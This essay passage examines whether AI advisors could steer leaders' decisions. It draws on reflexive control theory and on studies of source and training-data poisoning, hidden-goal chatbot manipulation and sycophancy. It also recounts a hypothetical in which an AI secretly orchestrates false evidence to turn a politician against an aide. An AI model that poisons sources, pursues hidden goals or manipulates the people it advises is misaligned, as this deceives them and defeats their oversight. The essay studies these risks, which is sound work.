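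### Planted and poisoned sources

An outsider may be able to steer an AI advisor without access to it or its developer, by placing material where the advisor will read it. The Soviet theorists had a similar situation in mind, except that the outsider now has to predict how an AI system will interpret the material. That could be easier than predicting how a leader will, because anyone can study a model that is sold to the public.

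The outsider could also be a third country that wants a border war between the two neighbors, as in Reid's eighth mechanism. It could plant reports online that each army is preparing to attack. If both governments' advisors read the same websites, the same campaign could alarm both leaders.

The planted material can reach an advisor while it prepares a briefing, or much earlier, in the text developers use to train the model. There is some evidence for both routes, but none of it concerns advice to leaders.

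In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. A study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* later that year found that only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation. It attributed this to chatbots drawing on such sites mainly when they can find little else on a subject. This is only partly reassuring for the mobilization case, because a remote border district may have little independent news coverage.

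Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. The number hardly changed with model size, although the larger models learned from far more text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish. The experiment didn't test planting a consistent preference for one side in a border dispute, which could be much harder.

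If planted material is misleading an advisor, other systems that read the same sources will tend to make the same mistake, even if different companies built them. The mistake should disappear when staff remove the planted material and run the briefing again. If it remains, the cause may lie in the model's training.

An advisor that reads only secret sources, such as satellite images and intercepted messages, would be less exposed to planted websites, but Ionov's mock installations could still fool it.

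### Steering that nobody intends

A spy who plants false reports or an executive who builds a secret loyalty into a model is a controller in the traditional sense. A system with its own goals might also qualify if it selected a decision and worked toward it. Sycophancy doesn't fit, because a developer who leaves a model sycophantic to please customers is seeking sales rather than a particular decision about mobilization.

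The judges in the Anthropic case disagreed about a similar question. The majority looked only at what the company did, while Henderson thought its purpose mattered. With reflexive control, the answer seems to depend on which part of the theory one uses.

The theory's claims about the target don't depend on anyone's purpose. A briefing that lowers the leader's estimate of the threat makes mobilization less likely, whether a foreign agent arranged it or the advisor learned in training to be reassuring.

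The theory's claims about the controller do assume that it acts on purpose. A controller hides, saves its influence for important decisions and responds to countermeasures. If a leader starts correcting for the advisor's bias, a foreign agent with a higher rank of reflection can exaggerate more to compensate. If the bias were only a habit, it wouldn't change in response, and the leader's correction would keep working.

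Training could make an advisor's unintended bias as hard to detect as one hidden on purpose. Suppose a developer retrains the advisor every few months using leaders' ratings of its briefings. Leaders give low ratings to obvious flattery but not to reassurance they fail to notice, so over several rounds the advisor learns to drop only the flattery.

Unintended steering might therefore adapt to a leader's defenses, but mainly when the developer retrains the model. A leader's staff could test this prediction by checking after each update whether their old correction still gives accurate estimates.

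## What experiments with AI advice have measured

An advisor steers a leader only if it changes the leader's decision. Many experiments on AI persuasion instead measure how strongly people agree with a statement before and after a conversation. Someone's agreement with a policy can rise by ten points on such a scale without changing how they vote or spend. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behavior were unrelated, so a change in opinion can't be taken as evidence of a change in decisions.

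An early demonstration steered people's choices without giving them advice. Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) used neural networks that model how people choose to train an artificial opponent to draw people toward behavior the experimenters had picked. It succeeded in three laboratory tasks, which involved choosing between actions, holding back a response and dealing with another player. This is close to what Lefebvre had in mind, although an advisor would have to influence people with words rather than through moves in a simple game.

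### Shifts in opinion

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on opinions about policy in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a leading AI model or a human persuader, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. All of these persuaders could earn bonuses for doing well.

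A conversation with the AI moved agreement by about 14 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The debaters moved it by 8.3 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and the ordinary workers by 4.7. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters reached 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner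 was making things up.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Everyone in these experiments was there to discuss the policy in question. In ordinary use, a chatbot instructed to promote a policy needs an occasion to mention it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The instruction stayed in place for eight weeks. The other participants used the chatbot without the instruction, and some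 of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot. On that measure, eight weeks of covert argument shifted 1% of votes, which is small enough to be chance, and the open conversation shifted 21%.

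Low exposure explains part of the gap. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and a list of suggested topics to create more openings. Counting only the people the arguments reached doubles the estimated effect to 0.068 standard deviations. For participants who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey, the same adjustment gives 0.14, so the effect of each mention may have faded quickly. That figure is less reliable because the researchers chose this group after the fact.

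Even 0.14 is well below 0.36, and the rest of the difference may be due to length. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one.

Weekly surveys also found no detectable covert effect in any week and no clear growth over time. The third of participants whose habits offered the most openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. This is only weak evidence against the worry that a year of small nudges would gradually change a leader's goals, because participants saw basic income mentioned in only two or three conversations on average in eight weeks, while a leader in a border crisis would read about the border every day.

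People who received the covert arguments were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased or to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. An intelligence service that had worked hard to gain control of a leader's advisor would have to take this seriously, because the leader might replace the advisor.

Participants also recognized the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, but it still influenced them. Only this visible form of influence worked in the experiment, although Russian writers on reflexive control insist on secrecy.

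### Shifts in choices

Covert influence worked much better when people were choosing a book. In the experiments by Salvi and colleagues, 2,012 people picked an e-book to receive from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choice would yield a sponsored book 20% of the time. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, which was not reliably more than with a search engine. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. When they also told it to hide the promotion, the share was 40.7%, and only 14.6% of participants in that group reported noticing any bias.

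Hiding the promotion therefore roughly halved the effect, measured as the increase over the 20% expected by chance, but it was still large. The choices were also fairly firm. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as anyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

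Sponsorship was random, though, so the sponsored books were no worse than the others. A person also loses very little when a chatbot persuades them to choose one novel over another.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would accept options that were bad for them. The researchers gave 233 participants invented problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some chatbots had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option, while others were meant only to help.

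In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the chatbot had a hidden incentive and 12.8% when it didn't. For purchases, the corresponding figures are 61.4% and 28.3% in the article's results section, but 62.3% and 35.8% in its abstract. Either way, the difference is more than 25 percentage points. Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

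However, nobody bought anything, and the products were unbranded and made up for the experiment. A change in how people rate imaginary options is better evidence about choices than a change in political opinion, but these ratings weren't choices with consequences.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured both beliefs and actions among 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of favoring one side, while the comparison group read cards that also favored one side. The results therefore measure the effect of a slanted conversation relative to slanted reading, and the total effect of slanted advice could be larger.

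The effects varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Beliefs, compared with slanted cards | Actions, compared with slanted cards |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | The AI changed them more | More people staked bonus money on the plan they had chosen, but requests to see a financial advisor didn't reliably rise |
| Public policy | The AI changed them more | More people agreed to sign a petition, but donations didn't reliably rise |
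| Health supplements | Mixed, and in one case the cards did better | No reliable difference |

The financial result is the most worrying for leaders because people had to weigh a risky option against a safe one. But the funds were fictional, the bonus was about a dollar, and the researchers suggest that a conversation may simply have helped people engage with technical details.

Akbulut and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions that gave the AI the same kind of hidden goal. One set told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, and the other told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies under the first set and 8.8% under the second, yet the two were about equally effective. Similarly, Sabour and colleagues found that giving their chatbot a list of established manipulation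 tactics didn't increase the rate of harmful switches. A hidden goal seems to produce most of the effect by itself. This fits the idea that an advisor can steer people without lying, although an instruction not to deceive doesn't guarantee honesty.

Two experiments on charitable giving reached opposite results. In one, a fourth study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a text conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

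*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sum and found no effect. About 450 people decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize with the Against Malaria Foundation if they won it. On average, they gave £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking with another participant and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but a study of this size could miss a real difference of a few pounds. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors, so a leader's high opinion of an advisor is poor evidence that the advisor is influencing them.

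But the researchers did not instruct this AI to raise or lower donations, so the experiment did not test steering. When they gave the model the decision directly, it gave the charity all £97 in all 20 tries. When it did suggest an amount in conversation, it suggested about £37, almost the same as the human advisors did. With users, the model mostly followed their preferences over any it had shown alone.

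*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, studies that kind of accommodation. They gave 1,510 Americans a selection from 30 decisions, most with real money at stake, such as how much to invest or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked with a chatbot for about three minutes. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% expected an agreeable chatbot to push people further the way they were already leaning.

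Instead, the gap between people leaning in opposite directions shrank by about a fifth. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, but the rest of what it said seems to have outweighed them. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the supporting share rose to 77%, it gave fewer objective facts, and the gap was about the same as among people who had decided alone.

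In this experiment, the harm from extra sycophancy was the loss of a benefit. A leader leaning against mobilization might not become more opposed to it after talking with a very sycophantic advisor, but would miss the correction that a more balanced advisor could have given. If an attack is coming, missing that correction can be just as harmful as becoming more opposed.

### Why the results differ

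Secrecy alone can't explain the pattern. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot hardly influenced anyone, while Salvi and colleagues' covert chatbot roughly doubled the share of people who picked a sponsored book. The table lists some other differences between the studies.

| Experiment | Was the conversation about the decision? | Did the AI have a goal? | What was at stake | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
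| Salvi and colleagues, hidden promotion | Yes | Yes | A book | Large |
| Sabour and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Nothing real | Large |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Yes | Yes | £1 | Large |
| Velez and colleagues, open argument | Yes | Yes | Nothing directly | Large |
| Velez and colleagues, covert argument | Rarely | Yes | Nothing directly | Very small |
| Maier and colleagues | Yes | No | A chance of £97 | None detected |

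The simplest explanation is that an AI can steer people only if it has a goal and talks with them about the matter it is trying to influence. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot did not talk with people about that matter, and Maier and colleagues' advisor had no goal.

A smaller test by Velez and colleagues supports this. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to present social media favorably to some of them. Compared with a balanced discussion, the slanted one moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and some of the shift remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but it suggests that covert influence works much better when people are already discussing the subject.

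The open and covert arguments also differed in length, timing and subject, so the tenfold gap between them does not measure the effect of secrecy alone. The book experiment gives a better estimate, because the chatbot did the same job with and without the instruction to hide it. Secrecy reduced the chatbot's effect by about half in that experiment.

#### Settled opinions and unfamiliar choices

The evidence is mixed on whether people are easier to steer on matters they haven't thought about. Steering worked on the book buyers and the investors, who were mostly judging things they had never seen before. The health supplements were just as unfamiliar, but there the AI did little better than the cards, possibly because the cards on supplements were unusually persuasive and participants found the AI repetitive on that subject.

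Other evidence that firm views or knowledge protect people from AI persuasion is also weaker than one might expect. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and still found almost no effect from covert persuasion. Participants with stronger views were no harder to move covertly than the rest. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledge may protect a leader somewhat, but these results don't suggest that it protects them much.

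#### Stakes

The clearest effects on real choices involved small stakes, a book and a pound. The £97 experiment involved more money but also removed the AI's goal, so it can't show whether higher stakes make people resist. None of these experiments varied only the stakes. The nearest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzles, in which payment and immediate feedback made people reject wrong advice more often, though still less than half the time. Higher stakes would probably reduce steering but not eliminate it.

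#### Control of the options

In the book experiment, putting sponsored books first had little effect unless the chatbot also promoted them, so order alone doesn't seem to be enough. Control of the list isn't necessary either, since Sabour and colleagues' chatbots moved people toward the harmful options even though participants saw the same four options from the start. Drawing up the list should in theory give an advisor an advantage, but none of these experiments isolated the effect of leaving out the best option, which a leader's advisor could easily do.

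#### Knowledge of the target

According to reflexive control theory, a controller does better by knowing the target well. The opponent that Dezfouli trained fits this prediction, but the experiments with conversation give it less support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion among people who knew nothing about each other. Akbulut and colleagues describe conflicting earlier results on personalization. One 2024 study found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a large 2025 study found only small gains. Sabour and colleagues gave all their chatbots the participants' personality scores, so their experiment can't show whether the scores helped.

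This is a problem for the theory, although an advisor could learn far more about a leader from several hundred conversations than a personality score shows. Knowing that a leader is anxious may be much less useful than knowing that the leader will mobilize at 50% and distrusts satellite photographs.

### How close this comes to a leader's briefing

A leader who asks an advisor whether to mobilize has already started a conversation about the decision, and in this respect a briefing is much more like the book experiment than the eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income. The leader may also decide within hours, before the effect fades, and the advisor can raise the subject again the next morning.

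In other ways the experiments probably overstate the risk. Most participants were online volunteers who decided alone, often about something that hardly mattered to them. A leader has a defense minister and a general staff to consult, and perhaps a public position to defend. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI also wrote nearly 2,000 words in a typical conversation, more than most two-page briefings contain. When it had to write short, slow messages, it was only about as persuasive as a well-trained human, which leaders have always had to deal with.

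An effect of a given size matters more when the leader is close to the threshold for mobilizing. Suppose an advisor could lower a leader's estimate of the chance of attack by 14 points, as far as the AI moved opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A leader at 60% would drop to 46% and not mobilize, while a leader at 80% would drop to 66% and still mobilize. The 14 points are only illustrative, because the experiments measured agreement with policies, not estimates of probability. But an advisor that briefs a leader every day could wait for a nearly balanced decision, whereas the experimenters had to work with participants however firmly they held their views.

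Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle most of this. It would give experienced decision-makers an AI advisor for several weeks, with a hidden goal in some cases and none in others, and compare their decisions. The decisions would have to be real but reversible, such as how a city divides its road repairs among districts. The hidden goal should favor different districts for different officials, so that the researchers could tell steering from good advice that happened to favor the same district. Officials would keep their usual staff and sources. They would also have to consent beforehand to an advisor that might be slanted, which would put them on guard and probably make the measured effect smaller than in practice.

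The same test could check the theory's claim about knowing the target by giving only some of the slanted advisors a record of the official's past decisions. If both groups steered equally well, keeping a leader's habits and thresholds secret from the advisor would be a weak defense.

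## Whether leaders can be steered this way

The evidence on whether an AI advisor could steer political, military and corporate leaders is indirect. Leaders have more experience of high-stakes decisions than the volunteers in most experiments on AI advice, and they are used to people trying to influence them.

### How leaders use AI

In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's generative AI on the Pentagon's network. He said the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every classified and unclassified network in the department, and he planned to open "all appropriate data" from military IT systems to AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes these remarks, along with a US Army general's comment that "Chat and I" had become "really close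 lately".

A few heads of government and ministers have described similar habits. In August 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often asked AI services for a second opinion. The same year, New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

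This is very different from an advisor that reads secret reports and briefs a leader every morning. Hegseth's announcement shows that commanders will have access to AI, but not that they will follow its advice. Even casual use, though, can introduce a mistake into an official decision. When police in Birmingham, England, argued for barring Israeli fans from a football match in 2025, their evidence included an earlier visit to the UK by the Israeli team. AI had made up the visit, and the local police chief later stepped down.

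Company executives' use of AI is better documented. Deloitte, the consulting firm, surveyed more than 9,000 people in 76 countries, including 1,761 executives, for its 2026 report on workplace trends. It found that 60% of executives regularly use AI to support their decisions. Only 5% said their organizations were leading in governing such decisions, according to Actupool, a site for actuaries. Deloitte sells advice on adopting AI, and "support" could mean anything from checking a figure to choosing which factory to close. Still, many executives seem to have started using AI this way before their companies worked out how to supervise it.

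Leaders may also get more agreement from AI than other people do. In TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, the industry analyst Kashyap Kompella points out that employees often keep their concerns from executives, so a chatbot can look like a welcome source of independent advice. But Kompella also describes research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked a question. When users stated the same claim as a fact, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher, and the gap grew when they sounded more certain, as leaders probably often do.

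### Two stories from Moscow

Writers on reflexive control often illustrate it with an episode from October 1993. President Boris Yeltsin had dissolved the Russian parliament, and his opponents were occupying its building, the White House. According to Thomas, they refused for days to leave or even come out to address their supporters. On the day of a huge demonstration, the police let protesters overrun a police communications post. The authorities then broadcast a staged conversation between two senior interior ministry officers about an imminent assault on the building. One of them kept repeating, "No matter what, get the Chechen."

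Ruslan Khasbulatov, the speaker of the parliament, was Chechen. Within minutes he appeared on the balcony with Alexander Rutskoi, the former vice president, and they told the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station. This gave Yeltsin a reason to act against both men.

If true, the story fits the definition almost perfectly, but Thomas heard it from a single interior ministry lieutenant in Moscow in 1994. Kamphuis repeats it, apparently relying on Thomas for the deception itself, so the second account adds little support. The story is also odd because men who expected an assault at any moment would presumably want the crowd to stay and shield them. The demonstrators had just broken through police lines, so Khasbulatov and Rutskoi may have sent them across the city to the television station because they thought they were winning. Even if the broadcast happened as the lieutenant described,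 it may have had no effect on the decision.

In the other standard example, the Soviets displayed fake missiles at military parades. The models had huge warheads, meant to suggest that each missile carried several. Soviet officials knew that foreign attachés attended the parades and would report in detail what they saw, so they also planted supporting evidence for Western intelligence services to find. According to Thomas, the aim was to get Western scientists to waste time copying technology that didn't exist.

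Thomas took this from a 1999 article in a Moscow newspaper, and Kamphuis also cites a report in the British newspaper the Independent. The deception is plausible, but neither Thomas nor Kamphuis names a Western project that it misdirected. It could also have backfired, because a government that overestimates its rival's missiles may build more of its own. The parades are evidence that the Soviet Union prepared information for particular readers, but not that it got the decision it wanted.

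A British operation that did not draw on Soviet theory has a much better record. In 1943, British intelligence dressed a corpse as an officer, gave it forged letters that pointed to landings in Greece and Sardinia, and arranged for the Germans to learn their contents. Germany sent reinforcements to Greece, including a tank division, and the Allies landed in Sicily. The British could follow the German reaction in decoded messages. Hitler was already worried about an attack in the Balkans, so the British mainly needed to confirm his fear.

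### Star Wars and Ukraine

Some Russians think the United States has used reflexive control most successfully. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Thomas reports the Russian argument that SDI drew the Soviet Union into an expensive technological race that exhausted its economy. Some Russians also wondered whether "information warfare" was a similar American trick, meant to make Russia spend heavily on technology beyond its reach.

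The argument depends on the Soviet Union having entered an arms race over SDI. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, examined official Soviet documents and concluded in 2017 that Moscow had quickly found ways to avoid one. It worked on missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could counter a defense, rather than trying to match the American program. If Podvig is right, Soviet leaders largely avoided the decision that SDI was supposedly meant to lead them to.

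Crimea is a stronger case. In 2014, fewer than 10,000 Russian troops took over all 190 Ukrainian military bases in Crimea in about three weeks, although Ukraine had 16,000 troops there with heavier vehicles. Kamphuis argues that Russia used reflexive control to make restraint look like the best option to Kyiv and NATO. Russia hid its soldiers' identity, denied involvement and massed other forces on Ukraine's eastern border. But Ukraine's government had taken office only days earlier, and the forces on the border were real, so a government with an accurate picture of the situation might also have held back.

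Russia tried many of the same methods before and during its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Dutch marine officer Jelmar de Kievit matched its actions to Komov's list of techniques:

| Technique | What Russia did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | State media called President Zelensky a Nazi who was planning genocide | Civilians in the south dug trenches and tracked Russian troops |
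| Division | Putin and Russian generals urged Ukrainian officers to overthrow their government or stand aside | The army held together |
| Deterrence | Hackers put threats on government websites, and state media falsely claimed control of the air | The army kept fighting and had more volunteers than weapons |
| Pacification and distraction | Officials called the troop build-up an exercise and drew attention to the Donbas region in the east | Ukraine kept its best units near the Donbas, and Russian troops outnumbered the defenders around Kyiv by 12 to 1 |
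| Pressure | Hackers posted a fake video of Zelensky surrendering | The fake was poor, and Zelensky answered it almost at once |

The operations that seem to have worked best confirmed something Ukraine's generals already had reason to believe. Russia had backed a war in the Donbas for eight years and often held large exercises near the border. The other operations required Ukrainians to believe things that their own experience contradicted, such as that their elected president was a Nazi. Even the apparent success is uncertain, since the Donbas was a real front line and Ukraine might have kept its best units there anyway.

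The naval officer F. Chausov proposed measuring a controller's risk as the difference between how well an operation will go if the enemy behaves as expected and how well it is sure to go whatever the enemy does. Russia took a very large risk by this measure when it invaded Ukraine. Its forward units included riot police meant to suppress unrest in Kyiv after its capture, who were of little use against an army that fought back.

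Putin may have been the clearest example of a misled leader in 2022. That March, US officials said his advisors were misinforming him about how badly the war was going because they were afraid to tell him the truth. This was an opposing government's intelligence assessment, but the riot police Russia sent into Ukraine suggest that someone in Moscow had badly misjudged the country. If the US officials were right, his advisors' fear distorted his view of the war more than any foreign controller did. A sycophantic AI advisor could mislead a leader in the same way, even without fear as a motive.

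### Can the theory be wrong?

Some critics have called reflexive control pseudoscience, and the way people identify cases of it gives them a good argument. In 1995, a shell killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo, and news reports blamed Bosnian Serb forces. Thomas describes how Andrei Demurenko, a Russian colonel stationed there, considered the incident an excellent example of reflexive control. Demurenko didn't claim to know who had fired the shell, so he hadn't identified who was doing the controlling. A UN war crimes tribunal later concluded that Bosnian Serb forces had indeed fired it.

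In another of Kamphuis's examples, NATO countries with troops in the Baltic states restricted soldiers' movements, in some cases to their barracks, so that Russian media couldn't exploit bad behavior. Kamphuis suggests that Russia may have wanted these restrictions, because soldiers are easier to slander if the locals never meet them. But if NATO had let the soldiers out and some had got drunk and started fights, that would have suited Russia too, so the theory fits either outcome and doesn't predict which to expect.

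De Kievit called the 2014 campaign very successful and thought the 2022 campaign had mostly failed, but saw no reason to dismiss the whole theory, since Ukrainians had perhaps become more alert to manipulation and Russia would learn from its mistakes. Both points are reasonable, but if success counts for the theory and failure only shows that the target was alert, no result can count against it. De Kievit also added a twelfth technique, "disruption", to Komov's list to cover attacks on technical systems such as satellite links and radar. Such attacks do affect what the other side decides, but so does almost anything that happens in a war.

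De Goeij takes a more favorable view, based on a review of the literature. She thinks elements of reflexive control could help structure the analysis of strategic behavior, and that they connect with more widely accepted research. John Merriam's 2023 article "One Move Ahead" is about diagnosing and countering the Russian version, an approach that assumes its use has recognizable signs.

These views are compatible with the criticism. The theory is useful as a list of the points at which someone could influence a decision, even if nobody can refute it. But testing whether the method works requires naming the intended decision in advance and counting any other decision as a failure. The 2022 invasion comes fairly close to such a test, because the riot police show what Moscow expected Ukraine to do, although it tested influence by an outside enemy rather than by an advisor inside the filter.

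### Are leaders less easily influenced than the public?

Research on politicians and officials gives little support to the idea that experience makes leaders better at spotting slanted advice. In decision experiments published in 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues found that sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to common biases as ordinary citizens. The wording of a choice strongly affected the risks the politicians took. They were also more inclined than citizens to keep putting resources into a failing project, and to prefer whatever option the researchers had described as current policy.

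An advisor could easily use this last tendency. In the mobilization case, "we have decided not to mobilize for now" and "we have not yet decided whether to mobilize" describe the same situation. But the first presents not mobilizing as the existing policy, which the politicians in these experiments would probably have been more reluctant to change.

In 2022, Joshua Kertzer analyzed 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tested on both political elites and the general public. The two groups' responses differed less than political scientists usually assume. This makes it harder to dismiss experiments on AI persuasion just because the participants were not leaders, although most of the treatments Kertzer analyzed did not involve AI.

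Leaders resist evidence that goes against their politics. In 2019, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues reported experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted figures about public and private services. The politicians often misread figures that conflicted with their views. Giving them more evidence made them rely on their existing views even more, although the researchers had expected it to reduce this bias.

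This should make it hard for an advisor to reverse a leader's settled opinion, and easy to strengthen one. Suppose a leader dislikes the idea of mobilizing. An advisor working against mobilization could supply 30 accurate reports that point in different directions, and the leader might well read them as a case for waiting. An advisor pushing for mobilization could have real trouble persuading the same leader. The German generals in 1943 and the Ukrainian generals in 2022 also seem to have been easiest to mislead in ways that fit what they already expected.

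Officials who prepare decisions for politicians have similar weaknesses. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri found framing effects and ideological bias among World Bank and UK Department for International Development staff, whose job was to weigh evidence impartially. Discussion with colleagues reduced some of the errors. It could also help leaders, who seldom decide entirely alone, but only if their colleagues haven't all read the same slanted briefing.

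### Officers with an AI planner

Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 came closer to the situation of a leader with an AI advisor. Military planners in the exercises used Donovan, a system built by the company Scale AI that ran GPT-4o on a classified network (Wilcox and Metcalf, *AI Command and Staff*, 2026).

The first exercise was a war game set in the Pacific. Because of earlier experience, the organizers discouraged the team from using AI at the start. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them defended it: "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of this delay.

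The error was an accident, not an attempt to steer these officers. But they were trained planners working as a group, and military staffs routinely check resource limits. If an honest mistake of that size can go unnoticed for half an hour, a deliberate omission that is harder to spot could presumably go unnoticed for longer.

In the second exercise, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they didn't simply adopt its advice. The proposal also left out Taiwan, which Donovan never mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that AI can't raise possibilities outside its data. But the students missed Taiwan too, and the exercise materials didn't mention it. GPT-4o was also more than a year old at the time, so its failures are weak evidence about current systems.

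Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. Neither exercise had a comparison group, so nobody knows whether a flawed plan from a respected colonel would have delayed the first team just as long. Donovan may also have made the students' proposal more aggressive.

### The politician and the aide

The LessWrong essay makes the fullest case that AI could steer people in government. It concerns AI far more capable than Donovan, systems that outperform people at every remote job and speed up AI research a hundredfold. In a hypothetical example, such an AI falsely tells a busy politician that a longtime advisor is secretly undermining them.

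The AI has earned the politician's trust. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, other evidence against the aide turns up, and the politician doesn't know that the AI has influenced most of it. The chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work. A think tank publishes graphs showing that the aide's foreign policy advice has been consistently poor. Constituents demand action on an issue that the aide said to ignore. When the politician asks for the other side of the argument, the AI supplies the weakest points it can find.

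Suppose the politician starts out thinking there is a 2% chance that the aide is disloyal, then hears six reports, each of which seems twice as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 64, and the probability rises to 57%. If all six repeat one claim by the same AI, they should count once, raising the probability to only about 4%. The AI could therefore make the politician much more suspicious without being eloquent, as long as the politician doesn't notice that the reports have a common origin.

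The author thinks AI could get most people to accept something slightly outside what they would normally believe, but could not convince them of just anything, such as that 1 + 1 = 3. Most of the argument is about incentives. A politician who has done well by trusting the AI has good reason to keep trusting it, and one who checks everything will fall behind rivals who don't.

A critic in the comments replied that human technical advisors are already in this position and are often quite biased. For example, they exaggerate threats in their own field or lean toward one party. They have some influence, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but the critic argued that this has not been deadly to democracies. The critic expected AI advisors to cause problems of roughly the same size, unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to AI on a massive scale.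 The critic saw building advisors that deserve such deference as the important task, and thought that calling the problem "persuasion" draws attention to the wrong thing.

The author answered that AI would combine the roles of executive assistant and trusted expert, and would shape much of what the politician reads. Human advisors have done limited damage because each could reach only a few decision-makers, and because leaders still mostly judged for themselves whether the advice was true. The author conceded that the AI might not need to be especially persuasive, since most of its influence would come from trust and control of information. The critic agreed that the temptation to defer to such capable systems would be strong, but still thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

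In the end, the critic disagreed with the essay mainly about which systems to worry about and what to call the problem. The critic has the better case on the name. In the essay's own story, the AI wins few arguments, and the politician believes it because it has been right before.

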